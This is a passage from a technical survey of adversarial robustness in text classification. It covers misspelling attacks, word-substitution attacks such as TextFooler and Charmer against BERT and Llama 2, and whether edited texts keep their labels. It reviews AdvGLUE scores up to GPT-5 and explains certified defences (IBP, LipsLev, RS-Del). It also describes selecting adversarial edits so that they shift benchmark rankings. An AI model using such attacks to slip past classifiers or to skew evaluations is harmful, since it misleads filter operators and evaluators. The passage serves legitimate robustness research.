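ByT5 and mT5 come in five sizes with matching numbers of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In the smallest version of mT5, the vocabulary takes up 85% of the parameters, compared with 0.3% in ByT5. ByT5 has larger layers instead, which may explain why its smallest version scores 80.5 on GLUE and the smallest mT5 scores 75.6. In the largest versions, mT5 is slightly ahead, with 90.7 to 90.1. A comparison of the two on misspelled text therefore reflects the difference in layer size as well as the effect of reading bytes, especially at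 small sizes.

*MANTa* (2022) separates the effect of the input unit from the effect of training on noisy text. It compares its own byte-level model, which learns how to group bytes, with the byte-level model ByT5 and the subword model T5 on text with random deletions, insertions and replacements at 5%, 10% or 15% of positions. The highest level is almost one error per word. When only the test text contained errors, all three models performed similarly. When the training text also contained errors, the two byte-level models adapted well at every level, while T5 quickly got worse. As in the translation results, reading small units makes it easier for a model to learn from misspelled text but doesn't by itself protect a model trained only on correct text.

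Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the effect of the input unit more strictly. They trained 14 language models that shared a design, data sources and starting weights but used different tokenizers. One tokenizer, ByT5's, divides text into bytes. Each model had about a billion parameters, not counting its vocabulary, and trained on about 100 billion tokens. The researchers then wrote 40 easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", and had native speakers translate them and alter them to reflect how people might type them. In Turkish, for example, "ş" became "s", as it often does when people use an English keyboard.

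The byte-level model was substantially more robust than those with standard subword tokenizers, and the pattern held at other model sizes. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than parameter count or training length. A model with TokenMonster, an unusual subword tokenizer that looks ahead before splitting text, was also substantially more robust than those with standard subword tokenizers.

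All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the byte-level model saw about 100 GB of text, while the one using Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer saw 471 GB. The byte-level model's robustness is therefore unlikely to come from having seen more misspellings. However, the benchmark does not search for the most harmful edits, so it doesn't show whether a byte-level model would also withstand an attack like HotFlip.

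### Large language models and misspelled questions

Large language models are much larger than the models in these comparisons and learn from huge amounts of web text, which includes many misspellings. *LiteToken* (2026) tested two from Alibaba, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B, on questions with altered words, and their performance fell by 1.78% and 0.98% respectively. These losses are much smaller than those of BERT under attack or of the 2017 translation systems, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

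Part of the remaining loss seems to come from the tokenizer. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Some pieces from intermediate steps rarely appear in correctly spelled text, so the model learns little about them, but a misspelling can make them appear. *LiteToken* removes these pieces, which reduced the losses to 0.82% and 0.29%. Differences this small are reliable only when measured on many questions.

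Carefully chosen edits can do far more damage, as Charmer's success against Llama 2 on SST-2 showed. The fast version of Charmer needed an average of 2.55 edits per sentence against Llama 2, compared with 1.74 against BERT. DeepWordBug's random misspellings succeeded on only 51% of the sentences against Llama 2, compared with 81% against BERT. Llama 2 thus resisted crude misspellings better than BERT, but had almost no advantage against carefully chosen ones. Its larger size may not explain the difference, because Llama 2 also learned from far more text and received the task as an instruction, whereas BERT had trained on labelled reviews.

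## Whether edited texts keep their label, and how newer models score on them

An attack counts as a success when it changes the model's answer, but the model has made a mistake only if the right answer stayed the same. Whether it stays the same depends on the kind of edit and the task.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, by Morris, Lifland and colleagues, includes an example from the film-review excerpts that supplied SST's sentences. The reviewer wrote that the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's classification switched from positive to negative. That counts as a successful attack, although many readers would probably agree that the new sentence is negative. In another review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film"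 to "films" made BERT classify the sentence as positive, which is a real error because the advice is still to skip it.

Topic labels stay correct under much larger changes of meaning. If "raised" becomes "cut" in "The central bank raised interest rates on Thursday", the sentence reports the opposite event but still belongs under business. A rule against changing the meaning would forbid this edit, even though the edit is a fair test of a topic classifier.

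Of the three datasets, MNLI has the labels that change most easily when a text is edited. For example, "A woman is playing the violin on a stage" entails "A woman is playing an instrument". If an attack replaces "woman" with "mother" in the second sentence, the pair becomes neutral, because the first sentence doesn't indicate whether she has children. A model that now answers "neutral" is right, but a test that keeps the original "entailment" label marks it wrong.

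### Stricter rules for word substitutions

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning of film and restaurant reviews, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the older genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers wanted. Half of TextFooler's texts also had more grammar errors than their originals, according to a grammar checker.

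The researchers then made TextFooler's rules stricter. A replacement needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and the whole text one of at least 0.98 to the original text. They chose both thresholds from people's ratings, and added a grammar check. These were the results against BERT:

| Dataset | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules |
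|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review excerpts | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The experiment shows that BERT was fairly robust within the smaller perturbation set. A more thorough search hardly changed this. On the film excerpts, the genetic algorithm succeeded 12.0% of the time under the strict rules, with about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27. The experiment does not show that most of TextFooler's original successes were invalid, because strict thresholds also reject harmless edits and leave the attack fewer versions to search.

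The word threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate on MNLI to 82.7%, compared with 44.4% for removing the sentence threshold and 15.4% for removing the grammar check. But nobody rated the MNLI edits, and the thresholds were based on ratings of single texts, so an edit can meet both thresholds and still change how two sentences relate.

Morris and colleagues also trained BERT on the edited film excerpts. TextFooler produced 7,382 of them, and the strict version produced 825. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust, which contradicts what Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler.

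### What readers notice

An edited text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label, so it helps to ask readers for the label directly. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) did this in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* with 378 adults and nine word-substitution attacks. The texts were film and service reviews of at most 50 words, and every edit had caused DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to misclassify the review. Each person labelled five altered and five unaltered texts, shown in random order, as positive or negative, and guessed whether a computer had changed them.

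Readers gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones, so the edits account for a drop of about 17 points. The paper's introduction states that readers would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class, but that figure is not adjusted for the 11% of unaltered texts on which readers also disagreed with the label.

The figure was 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly below that for unaltered texts, but 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, little better than chance. BAE and CLARE have a language model fill a gap in the sentence, which can replace a word with its antonym because "good" and "bad" fit most gaps equally well. BERT-Attack uses the same technique, and *Adversarial GLUE* describes filtering out its antonyms with a dictionary for this reason.

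This casts some doubt on recent comparisons that use BAE as a baseline. The evolutionary attack of Singh and colleagues also looks for words that fit the context, but it sets no minimum similarity and changes almost twice as many words as BAE. They measure meaning only with an automatic similarity score. Some of the 65 points of accuracy that BERT lost to this attack on film reviews may therefore come from reviews whose verdict the edits had changed and which BERT classified correctly. This is less of a concern for news topics.

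Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of replaced words and whether readers gave a text its original label. Replacing more words did make texts more suspicious, less clear and less faithful to the original meaning. Limiting the number of replacements may therefore do little to preserve the label, since one badly chosen word can change it.

Readers judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the unaltered ones. When told how many words had changed, they identified about half of the changed words. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that such texts are no real threat where people read them, because a phishing email in odd English makes its victims suspicious. That seems right for phishing, but less so for spam when the sender only needs to get past a filter and doesn't mind sounding strange.

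The study covers only sentiment. For AG's News, the closest evidence is HotFlip's reader test, in which character edits barely affected how people classified the texts.

### How AdvGLUE selects its texts

AdvGLUE, the dataset that *Adversarial GLUE* introduced in 2021, has people check the labels before any model takes the test. Its makers built it as follows:

1. They took all 872 validation sentences of SST-2, and samples of 1,000 from larger GLUE tasks such as MNLI.
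2. They attacked three models (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models voting together) with five word-level attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and three attacks that rewrite the sentence structure.
3. They kept an edited text only if it also fooled the other two models.
4. They dropped texts with more than 15% of the words changed and, among the rewritten sentences, kept those closest to the original.
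5. Five trained crowd workers labelled each remaining text. It stayed in if at least four agreed and their label was the original one.
6. They added material from four other sources without this check. Some of it consists of distractions, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true". The rest comes from test items that people wrote, or wrote templates for, to expose weaknesses.
7. They published about a tenth of the result with its labels and kept the rest as a hidden test set, with 1,420 texts for SST-2 and 1,864 pairs for MNLI.

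The material from step 6 makes up about a third of the SST-2 test texts and two fifths of the MNLI pairs. Some of it isn't edited text. For example, the SST-2 item "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" tests whether a model understands the order of events. An AdvGLUE score therefore reflects both robustness to edits and the ability to handle harder questions.

The abstract of *Adversarial GLUE* says that around 90% of edits are invalid or ambiguous, but the paper's detailed figures don't support this. For word-level attacks on SST-2, the filters removed 89.6% of the successful edits. That total includes 61.5% that failed to fool the other models and 16.0% that changed too many words, and neither is evidence that the label changed. The crowd workers rejected only 12.0%.

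The better question is how many edits failed among those that the workers saw. The following shares follow from the published rejection rates:

| Attack | Rejected by workers, SST-2 | Rejected by workers, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (typing errors) | 22% | 35% |
| BERT-Attack | 52% | 80% |
| TextFooler | 63% | 78% |
| All five word-level attacks | 53% | 71% |

Texts with typing errors keep their label far more often than texts with substitutions, and MNLI texts keep theirs least often. Some of the workers' rejections on MNLI are unrelated to the edits, because people often disagree about unaltered pairs too. The effect of the edits is clearer on SST-2, where agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.74 for unaltered sentences and averaged 0.26 for edited ones before the workers' rejections were applied.

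The 63% for TextFooler seems to conflict with the finding by Dyrmishi and colleagues that readers mostly kept the label after its edits. One reason is that four out of five workers had to agree, a stricter test than the average reader's choice. Another may be the transfer filter, which kept only edits that fooled three models. This probably favours edits that change the correct label, since those should change any good model's answer.

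Newer benchmarks sometimes use language models for this check. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that return a choice or a probability instead of text. It started with 7,802 altered questions and kept the 5,586 whose answers its reviewing models judged to be unchanged, including 69% of those altered by synonym substitution. Altered questions that fooled a model went through a stricter second review, because a wrong label inflates the attack success rate only in those cases. This is much cheaper than hiring readers, but the reviewing models may make mistakes on the same edits as the model under test.

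### Scores from BERT to GPT-5

A score on AdvGLUE is a model's accuracy on a fixed set of texts, most of which three older models misclassified. It is not an adversarial accuracy as defined earlier, because nobody attacks the model being tested.

In 2021, the large version of BERT fell from 93.2% on GLUE's SST-2 validation sentences to 33.0% on AdvGLUE, and from about 86% to 28% on MNLI. Both AdvGLUE scores are worse than random guessing, but BERT was one of the models that the texts had been selected to fool. ELECTRA, which was not used in the selection, scored even lower on MNLI, with 14.6% on the matched pairs.

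*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same hidden test set. Both received only an instruction, while the older models had trained on GLUE's labelled examples.

| Model | SST-2 | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 33.0% | 28.7% | 27.1% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 58.5% | 50.8% | 39.6% |
| ALBERT (largest) | 66.8% | 51.8% | 44.2% |
| DeBERTa (large) | 57.9% | 58.4% | 52.5% |
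| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 57.7% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 68.0% |

GPT-4 scored highest on the altered texts in both tasks, although it did worse on clean text. On the unaltered versions of the SST-2 test texts, it scored 87.4%, while the best model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard scored 96.0%. That model's score dropped to 59.1% on the altered texts.

The newest scores come from *aiXamine* (2026), a leaderboard for the safety and security of language models that has two columns for each task. The first column seems to be the public portion of AdvGLUE, which has 148 SST-2 texts, because GPT-5's SST-2 score of 72.30% matches 107 correct answers out of 148. The second is probably AdvGLUE++, an extension that *DecodingTrust* introduced, with texts from attacks on newer language models, such as Alpaca, instead of on BERT and RoBERTa.

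| Model | SST-2, AdvGLUE | MNLI, AdvGLUE | SST-2, probably AdvGLUE++ | MNLI, probably AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 50.4% | 77.9% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.5% | 74.4% | 78.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 56.1% | 51.2% | 66.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 67.6% | 71.9% | 73.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 73.6% | 82.1% | 47.1% |

GPT-5 scores only slightly higher on AdvGLUE than GPT-4 did in 2023. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was tested on the hidden test set and GPT-5 on the public portion. On SST-2, GPT-5's lead of seven texts over the large Qwen model could easily be chance, since the margin of error with 148 texts is about seven percentage points. The MNLI percentages are consistent with a set of only 121 pairs.

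The scores can't show whether this plateau is a lasting weakness of large language models unless they are compared with accuracy on the same texts before editing. GPT-4 mislabelled about one in eight of the unaltered SST-2 sentences. If GPT-5 mislabels the same share, the edits explain only around half of its errors.

The most surprising results are in the last column, where Qwen3.5-4B, with about four billion parameters, beats GPT-5 by 13 points, and GPT-4o does little better than guessing among three labels. Judging by general ability, one would expect the reverse. The set may contain many pairs whose right label has changed, in which case a more accurate model loses points for correct answers. Asante and colleagues list TextFooler and SememePSO among the attacks used to build AdvGLUE++, and for AdvGLUE the crowd workers rejected more than three quarters of the MNLI edits they saw from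 each of these attacks. Differences in how the models phrase their answers could also contribute.

Asante and colleagues used AdvGLUE++ to study compressed models and concluded that compression generally makes models more robust. They measured robustness as the drop in accuracy from clean to altered texts. That drop also shrinks when a model gets worse on clean text, so the conclusion depends on how much clean accuracy the compressed models kept.

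The published scores cover BERT-type models, several open models and OpenAI's models up to GPT-5, which newer ones have since replaced. AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ don't include AG's News because it was never part of GLUE. The 2021 results also don't include any character-level convolutional network.

### Why an old model's failures may be easy for a new one

Suppose every text has 50 allowed edits, and two models each mislabel 2% of the edited versions, at random and independently of each other. Trying every edit then finds one that the first model mislabels for 64% of the texts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The second model labels 98% of those edited texts correctly, so it appears almost immune, but a new search against it would also succeed on 64% of the texts.

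Models share some weaknesses, and AdvGLUE's transfer filter selects for texts that exploit them, which is why ELECTRA did so badly. Even so, the typing errors lost most of their effect on GPT-4. Averaged over the GLUE tasks, TextBugger's edits succeeded against it 9.4% of the time, TextFooler's 24.9%, and rewritten sentences or added distractions 31.6%. A high score on an old set is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which may be much lower. Charmer, which searched for new edits against Llama 2 itself, succeeded on more than 90% of SST-2 sentences.

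The choice of target model can also distort rankings. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, edited 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. With ordinary attacks, the average difference between the target's loss of accuracy and the other two models' losses rarely exceeded five points. The researchers then accepted an edit only if the target got the question wrong and the others got it right. They report that edits selected this way can change which model scores highest. The same could happen by accident on any fixed test set that contains one model's failures.

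### The wording of the instruction

A large language model's score can also vary with the instruction it is given. *DecodingTrust* tried three instructions: a short one, one with a longer description of the task, and one warning that an adversary may have added typos or swapped synonyms. It found no significant effect on robustness overall. GPT-4's average on the altered texts was 78.2% with the short instruction and 78.4% with the warning.

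Some individual results changed more than the averages did. With the warning, GPT-4's accuracy on the altered SST-2 texts rose from 69.9% to 75.1%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 62.6% to 58.7%. On question pairs from QQP, the wording of the instruction affected GPT-3.5's accuracy far more than AdvGLUE's edits did. The longer task description lowered its accuracy from 85.4% to 61.1% on unaltered pairs and from 82.0% to 56.2% on altered ones. With the short instruction, the edits lowered it by less than four points.

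Part of the problem is that a language model can give an answer that isn't on the list. With the warning, GPT-3.5 did so for 9.8% of the altered texts, often replying that the sentence was jumbled or unclear. GPT-4 rarely did so, but when it did, its answer was often "neutral". That counts as wrong, even though "neutral" may be the best description of a review after an attack has obscured its key word.

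### Test texts in the training data

Large language models learn from web text, which may include the test sets. The labels for SST-2's validation sentences, MNLI's validation pairs and the AG's News test texts are all public. AdvGLUE's public portion has been online with its labels since 2021.

Contamination can bias a robustness result in either direction. A model that has memorised a test sentence and its label will score too high on clean text. If it still produces that label from memory after a small edit, its score under attack will also be too high, and it will look more robust than it is. If only the exact wording triggers the memorised label, only its clean accuracy will be inflated, and it will look more fragile than it is.

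GPT-4's clean scores are weak evidence that it had not memorised the labels wholesale. It labelled about 87% of the SST-2 texts and 83% of the matched MNLI pairs correctly. AdvGLUE's originals came from validation sets with public labels, so a model that had memorised all those labels would score close to 100%. GPT-5's 72% on AdvGLUE's public SST-2 texts is similar evidence. These scores don't rule out that the models remember some of the items. A direct test would require the training data, which OpenAI has not released, or newly written texts of the same kind.

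Memorisation might be easier to detect on AG's News, because its labels partly reflect how articles were filed in one news collection. People in HotFlip's reader test matched the labels about 87% of the time. A language model that matched them much more often without any labelled examples would probably have been trained on the collection.

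## How to prove that no allowed edit changes the answer

When an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded. To prove that a text is safe, a researcher has to either run the model on every version in the perturbation set or calculate the furthest the model's scores can move across that set. With small convolutional networks and a small edit budget, researchers can do both and see how often the calculation fails to prove that a safe text is safe.

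### Counting the versions

The keyboard rule of Huang and colleagues gives each letter exactly one allowed typo, which makes the versions easy to count. Write C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* letters out of *n*. With a budget of *d* typos, a text of *n* letters then has

C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

versions, where the first term is the original text. For the 26 letters of "you 've seen them a million times" and three typos, the sum is 1 + 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,952. The largest case in the SST test set has 205 letters and 1,436,026 versions, again counting the original.

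A fourth typo would raise that to almost 73 million, and Huang and colleagues tried every version only for up to three typos. On AG's News, where *n* can be 721, they stopped at two typos, which allow up to 260,282 versions. A third would raise that to over 62 million.

The number of versions grows much faster when each letter has more possible replacements. With 69 instead of one, the term for *i* edits would be 69*ⁱ* times as large, and the 26-letter sentence would have about 1.5 million versions with two edits.

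### Calculating limits layer by layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids this growth. It replaces each number inside the network with a lowest and a highest possible value, and calculates each layer's limits from those of the layer before it.

The hard part is the input. One could give each input number its own range, wide enough for every allowed typo, but then all the letters could change at once, even with a budget of one. Huang and colleagues instead treat each version of the text as a point in space. The original and the versions with a single typo are the corners of a shape, and for a budget of *d* typos each corner moves *d* times as far from the original:

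corner = original + *d* × (single-typo version − original)

With *d* = 2, a text with typos in two letters lies halfway between the stretched corners for those two letters, so the shape contains it. The same reasoning works for larger budgets, so a text of 26 letters needs only 27 corners, however many typos the budget allows.

A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum, which always has its lowest and highest values over such a shape at corners. The filter from the earlier example gives 4 for the "own" in "township". Suppose the allowed typos are "p" for "o", "e" for "w" and "m" for "n".

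| Window | Filter output | Change from the original | Value at the corner for two typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| own | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| pwn | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| oen | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| owm | 2 | −2 | 0 |

With one typo, the output lies between 2 and 4. With two, the corners give limits of 0 and 4. The real minimum is 1, for "pwm" or "oem", so the lower limit is safe but too low. It is too low because the stretched corner for "owm" counts the typo in "n" twice. (The actual network first turns each character into 150 learned numbers, but this still amounts to one weight per character and position.)

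IBP applies the ReLU to both limits. In later layers, it calculates the lowest possible value of a weighted sum from the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. Suppose the first filter's output lies between 0 and 4, a second filter's lies between 1 and 3, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result lies between 0 − 3 = −3 and 4 − 1 = 3. Perhaps no text gives −3, because the typos that lower the first output are not the ones that raise the second. IBP ignores such connections, and the excess width in its limits accumulates from layer to layer.

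At the end, every class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class, no allowed version changes the label. If it isn't, the text may still be safe, but IBP can't prove it.

Huang and colleagues count two forward passes, one for each set of limits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that every version with one typo also has to go through the first layers. An AG's News text can therefore need up to 722 partial runs, still far fewer than the 260,282 full runs needed to try every version with two typos.

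### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

On a network with ordinary training, the limits are usually too loose to prove much. Huang and colleagues therefore made the limits part of the training. They add a second loss, computed from the worst case that IBP allows, in which the correct class gets its lowest score and every other class its highest:

total loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss

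The weight κ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0.25, so the network first learns the task and then increasingly learns to keep its limits tight. Suppose the correct class scores 2 and the other class 0, but the worst-case scores are 0.5 and 1. The network gives the correct class a probability of 88% on the original text and 38% in the worst case, for losses of 0.13 and 0.97. With κ at 0.25, the combined loss is 0.76, so the network still has much to improve on this text, although ordinary training would have little left to improve.

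The table compares this kind of training with three others for character-level networks, allowing up to three typos on SST and two on AG's News. Training with random typos uses one altered copy of each training text, and adversarial training uses HotFlip.

| Training | SST, clean | SST, HotFlip | SST, exact | AG's News, clean | AG's News, HotFlip | AG's News, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
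| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| Verifiable (IBP) | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Huang and colleagues show the verified accuracies only in graphs. For the IBP-trained networks, these accuracies are close to the exact figures in the table.

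Adversarial training did far better on AG's News than on SST. Its exact robust accuracy on AG's News was 81.6%, only 5.5 points below verifiable training, and its clean accuracy was the highest of any method. It also did well on SST with a word-level network and synonym substitutions, reaching 74.6% compared with 76.5% for verifiable training. An SST sentence has at most 5,136 versions with three synonym substitutions, so there are far fewer for an attack used in training to miss. Verifiable training seems most worthwhile when the perturbation set is large and single edits have a large effect.

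Up to three typos lower the verifiable SST network's score by only 1.1 points, from 74.2. Training also adjusts the numbers that represent each character, so the network may have learned nearly the same numbers for neighbouring keys. That would not protect it against a missing letter or a letter from the other side of the keyboard, and the proof covers neither.

### When every word can change

Jia and colleagues also used IBP, but against synonym substitutions with no limit on how many words change. Each word has up to eight substitutes, chosen using word vectors that keep antonyms apart, and a language model filters out those that make the sentence too improbable. Because all the words can change at once, a reasonable starting point here is a separate range for each number in a word's vector, from the lowest to the highest value among the word and its substitutes.

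These ranges can still be much too wide if the substitutes' vectors are scattered. Jia and colleagues added a layer that transforms each word's vector before the ranges are calculated, and trained it with the rest of the network. Without this layer, their convolutional networks reached at most 52.2% verified accuracy on IMDB validation reviews. With it, they reached the 74.2% on test reviews reported earlier. An LSTM reached 63.0%, possibly because it updates its summary after every word, which gives the ranges many more chances to widen.

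They also considered a much simpler defence, which treats all words connected by a chain of substitutions as the same word. But this would put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Jones and colleagues ran into the same problem with typos.

Once training is over, the calculation takes 5 seconds for 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack. The robust network's remaining mistakes are also easier to anticipate, because the attack usually succeeded on reviews that the network had originally classified with low confidence. The network had more than 70% confidence in the correct class for only 14% of these reviews, compared with 92% for the ordinary network when the attack succeeded against it.

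On SNLI, where only the hypothesis could change, the best verified accuracy was 72.7%, from a model that adds up the word vectors of each sentence before comparing the two. So proofs are possible for entailment, but these do not cover edits to the premise, and the researchers did not test MNLI.

In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked how far a word's vector can move before the label changes. Calculating this distance exactly is NP-hard, and in practice impossible for all but very small networks, so they calculated an upper and a lower limit instead. They found the upper limit by searching for substitutions that change the label. For the lower limit, they bounded each layer's output above and below with linear functions, then passed these bounds through the network.

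They tested small convolutional networks and LSTMs on SST, AG's News and two other datasets. For some IMDB reviews, the guaranteed distance was larger than the whole space of word vectors, so replacing any single word, even with an unrelated one, could not change the network's answer. At the other extreme, replacing "U.S." with "China" changed the predicted category of one AG's News text from science and technology to world news.

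### How far one edit can move the margin

Insertions and deletions cause trouble for IBP because they change the length of the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues handle them with LipsLev, which works with the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. LipsLev calculates a number *G* such that one insertion, deletion or replacement can never change the margin by more than *G*. A number of this kind is a Lipschitz constant, which is where the method gets its name. The number of edits that a text can certainly withstand is then

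certified edits = margin ÷ *G*, rounded down

If *G* is 1 and the margin is 2.4, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.4. A third edit could make it negative, so the proof covers only two. The proof takes one run of the network, on the original text.

For a network with a single convolutional layer, *G* is the product of three factors:

1. The largest change that one edit can make to the characters' vectors. For a replacement, this is the greatest distance between any two characters' vectors, and for an insertion or deletion it is the length of the longest vector.
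2. The combined size of the filter weights. A character takes each place in the filter's window once as the filter slides past, so the sizes of the weights at all the places are added together.
3. The size of the difference between two classes' weights in the last layer.

Suppose that no edit changes the vectors by more than 0.5, that the filters have five places with weights of size 0.4 each, and that the last factor is 1. Then *G* = 0.5 × (5 × 0.4) × 1 = 1. The ReLU can't increase a difference between two numbers, so it doesn't increase *G*.

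An insertion also shifts all the later characters by one place. The proof lines up the two sequences by adding zeros where one has a gap, so that the shift doesn't count as a change at every position. The network sums the filter outputs over the text, which is easier to handle than averaging them, because an extra character would change the number that an average divides by.

This method fails on ordinarily trained networks. One for SST-2 had a clean accuracy of 89.0% but a verified accuracy of 0%, with a *G* of about 2,850. The researchers first added a penalty for a large *G* to the training loss. A weak penalty left the verified accuracy at zero, while a strong one raised it to 55.7% but lowered the clean accuracy to 56.2%. Giving every text the same label would also score 55.7% on this sample, and no edit can change a constant answer, so the strong penalty had mostly taught the network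 to ignore its input.

LipsLev instead divides each layer's output by that layer's own factor, which keeps *G* at 1 or below throughout training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared three ways of measuring the size of a vector. The ordinary Euclidean length gave the best results on AG's News, with a clean accuracy of 74.80%:

| Measure, AG's News | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy (Charmer) | 62.20% | 46.47% |
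| Exact robust accuracy | 62.07% | too slow to compute |
| Verified accuracy, LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Verified accuracy, IBP | 29.10% | not possible |

With one edit allowed, the share of texts that LipsLev proves safe is 23 percentage points below the share that are actually safe. LipsLev has to assume that the most damaging character meets the most sensitive weights, even if that can't happen in the given text. But it takes only about a hundredth of a second per text, while trying every edited version takes 29 seconds. The adapted form of IBP was slightly slower than trying every version, because every edited text still had to go through the first layers. It also couldn't handle more than one edit, because stretching the corners doesn't work for insertions and deletions.

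IBP did better in some other cases. On SST-2, with a different measure of size, it verified 33.94% of the sentences, compared with 14.68% for LipsLev. When two edits were allowed, LipsLev verified at most 1.83% of the SST-2 sentences.

Shorter texts were harder to verify. The AG's News texts that LipsLev could verify for one edit averaged 259 characters, while those it couldn't averaged 228. On SST-2 the averages were 127 and 98. Trying every edit gave the same pattern, so the proof method isn't the only cause. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that changing one character tends to alter the meaning of a long text less. The network's design may also contribute, because it adds up evidence over the whole text while the effect of one edit stays the same size.

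Results on Fake-News, a dataset of much longer texts, fit this pattern. On 1,000 of its texts, one type of network had a clean accuracy of 95.90%. Its verified accuracy was 88.93% for one edit, 75.97% for two, 24.13% for five and 4.27% for ten.

### Why 87.1% and 38.80% are not rival scores

Both numbers measure how well a character-level convolutional network withstands small edits on AG's News. Someone reading the two papers quickly might conclude that the field's results got worse between 2019 and 2025.

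| | Huang and colleagues | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed edits | One neighbouring key for each letter | Any insertion, deletion or replacement |
| Edit budget | 2 | 1 |
| Most versions of a text with one edit | 722 | 85,686 |
| Training | Against up to three keyboard typos | To limit the effect of any edit |
| Clean accuracy | 87.6% | 74.80% |
| Exact robust accuracy | 87.1% | 62.07% |
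| Verified accuracy | Shown only in a graph | 38.80% |

The 87.1% comes from trying every version and the 38.80% from a proof known to miss safe texts, so the closest comparison is between 87.1% and 62.07%. These two figures differ by 25 points, but they measure different things. The keyboard rule doesn't cover a missing letter, an extra space or a "q" in place of a "p".

A test that allows more versions of a text isn't necessarily harder. With two typos, the keyboard rule allows up to 260,282 versions, three times as many as the looser rule allows with one edit. But each typo can only change one letter in one specific way, and the network had been trained against exactly these changes. Under the looser rule, an attacker can choose the most damaging character for the most sensitive place.

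A direct comparison would test both kinds of network under both rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran IBP under their own rule, but on networks trained for LipsLev. They considered it impractical to train networks for IBP because each training text would have tens of thousands of single-edit versions.

### Proofs from random deletion

A different kind of proof needs no knowledge of the network's layers. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) derives one for classifiers that take a vote over randomly shortened copies of an input. The guarantee applies to the result of the vote. (A different Huang led the 2019 work on keyboard typos.)

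Suppose that someone changes *r* words of a text and that the method deletes each word with probability *p*. The chance that it deletes all the changed words is *pʳ*, and in that case the remains look just like remains of the original text. The edits can therefore affect at most a share 1 − *pʳ* of the votes. The leading class could lose that share and the second class could gain it, so the label is safe as long as

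lead > 2 × (1 − *pʳ*)

where the lead is the first class's share of the votes minus the second's. If the method deletes 80% of the words, one edit requires a lead of 40 percentage points, two edits 72 points and three edits 97.6 points. Four edits are out of reach even for a unanimous vote. The argument also works for inserted and deleted words, although the method itself only deletes.

A higher deletion rate allows larger certificates but leaves the classifier with less of the input. Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested this on malware detection with MalConv, a convolutional network that takes the raw bytes of a program as input. Without deletion, its accuracy was 98.9%. With 99% of the bytes deleted, accuracy was 98.1% and the median certificate covered 68 edited bytes. With 99.9% deleted, the median certificate grew to 688 bytes, but accuracy fell to 83.7%.

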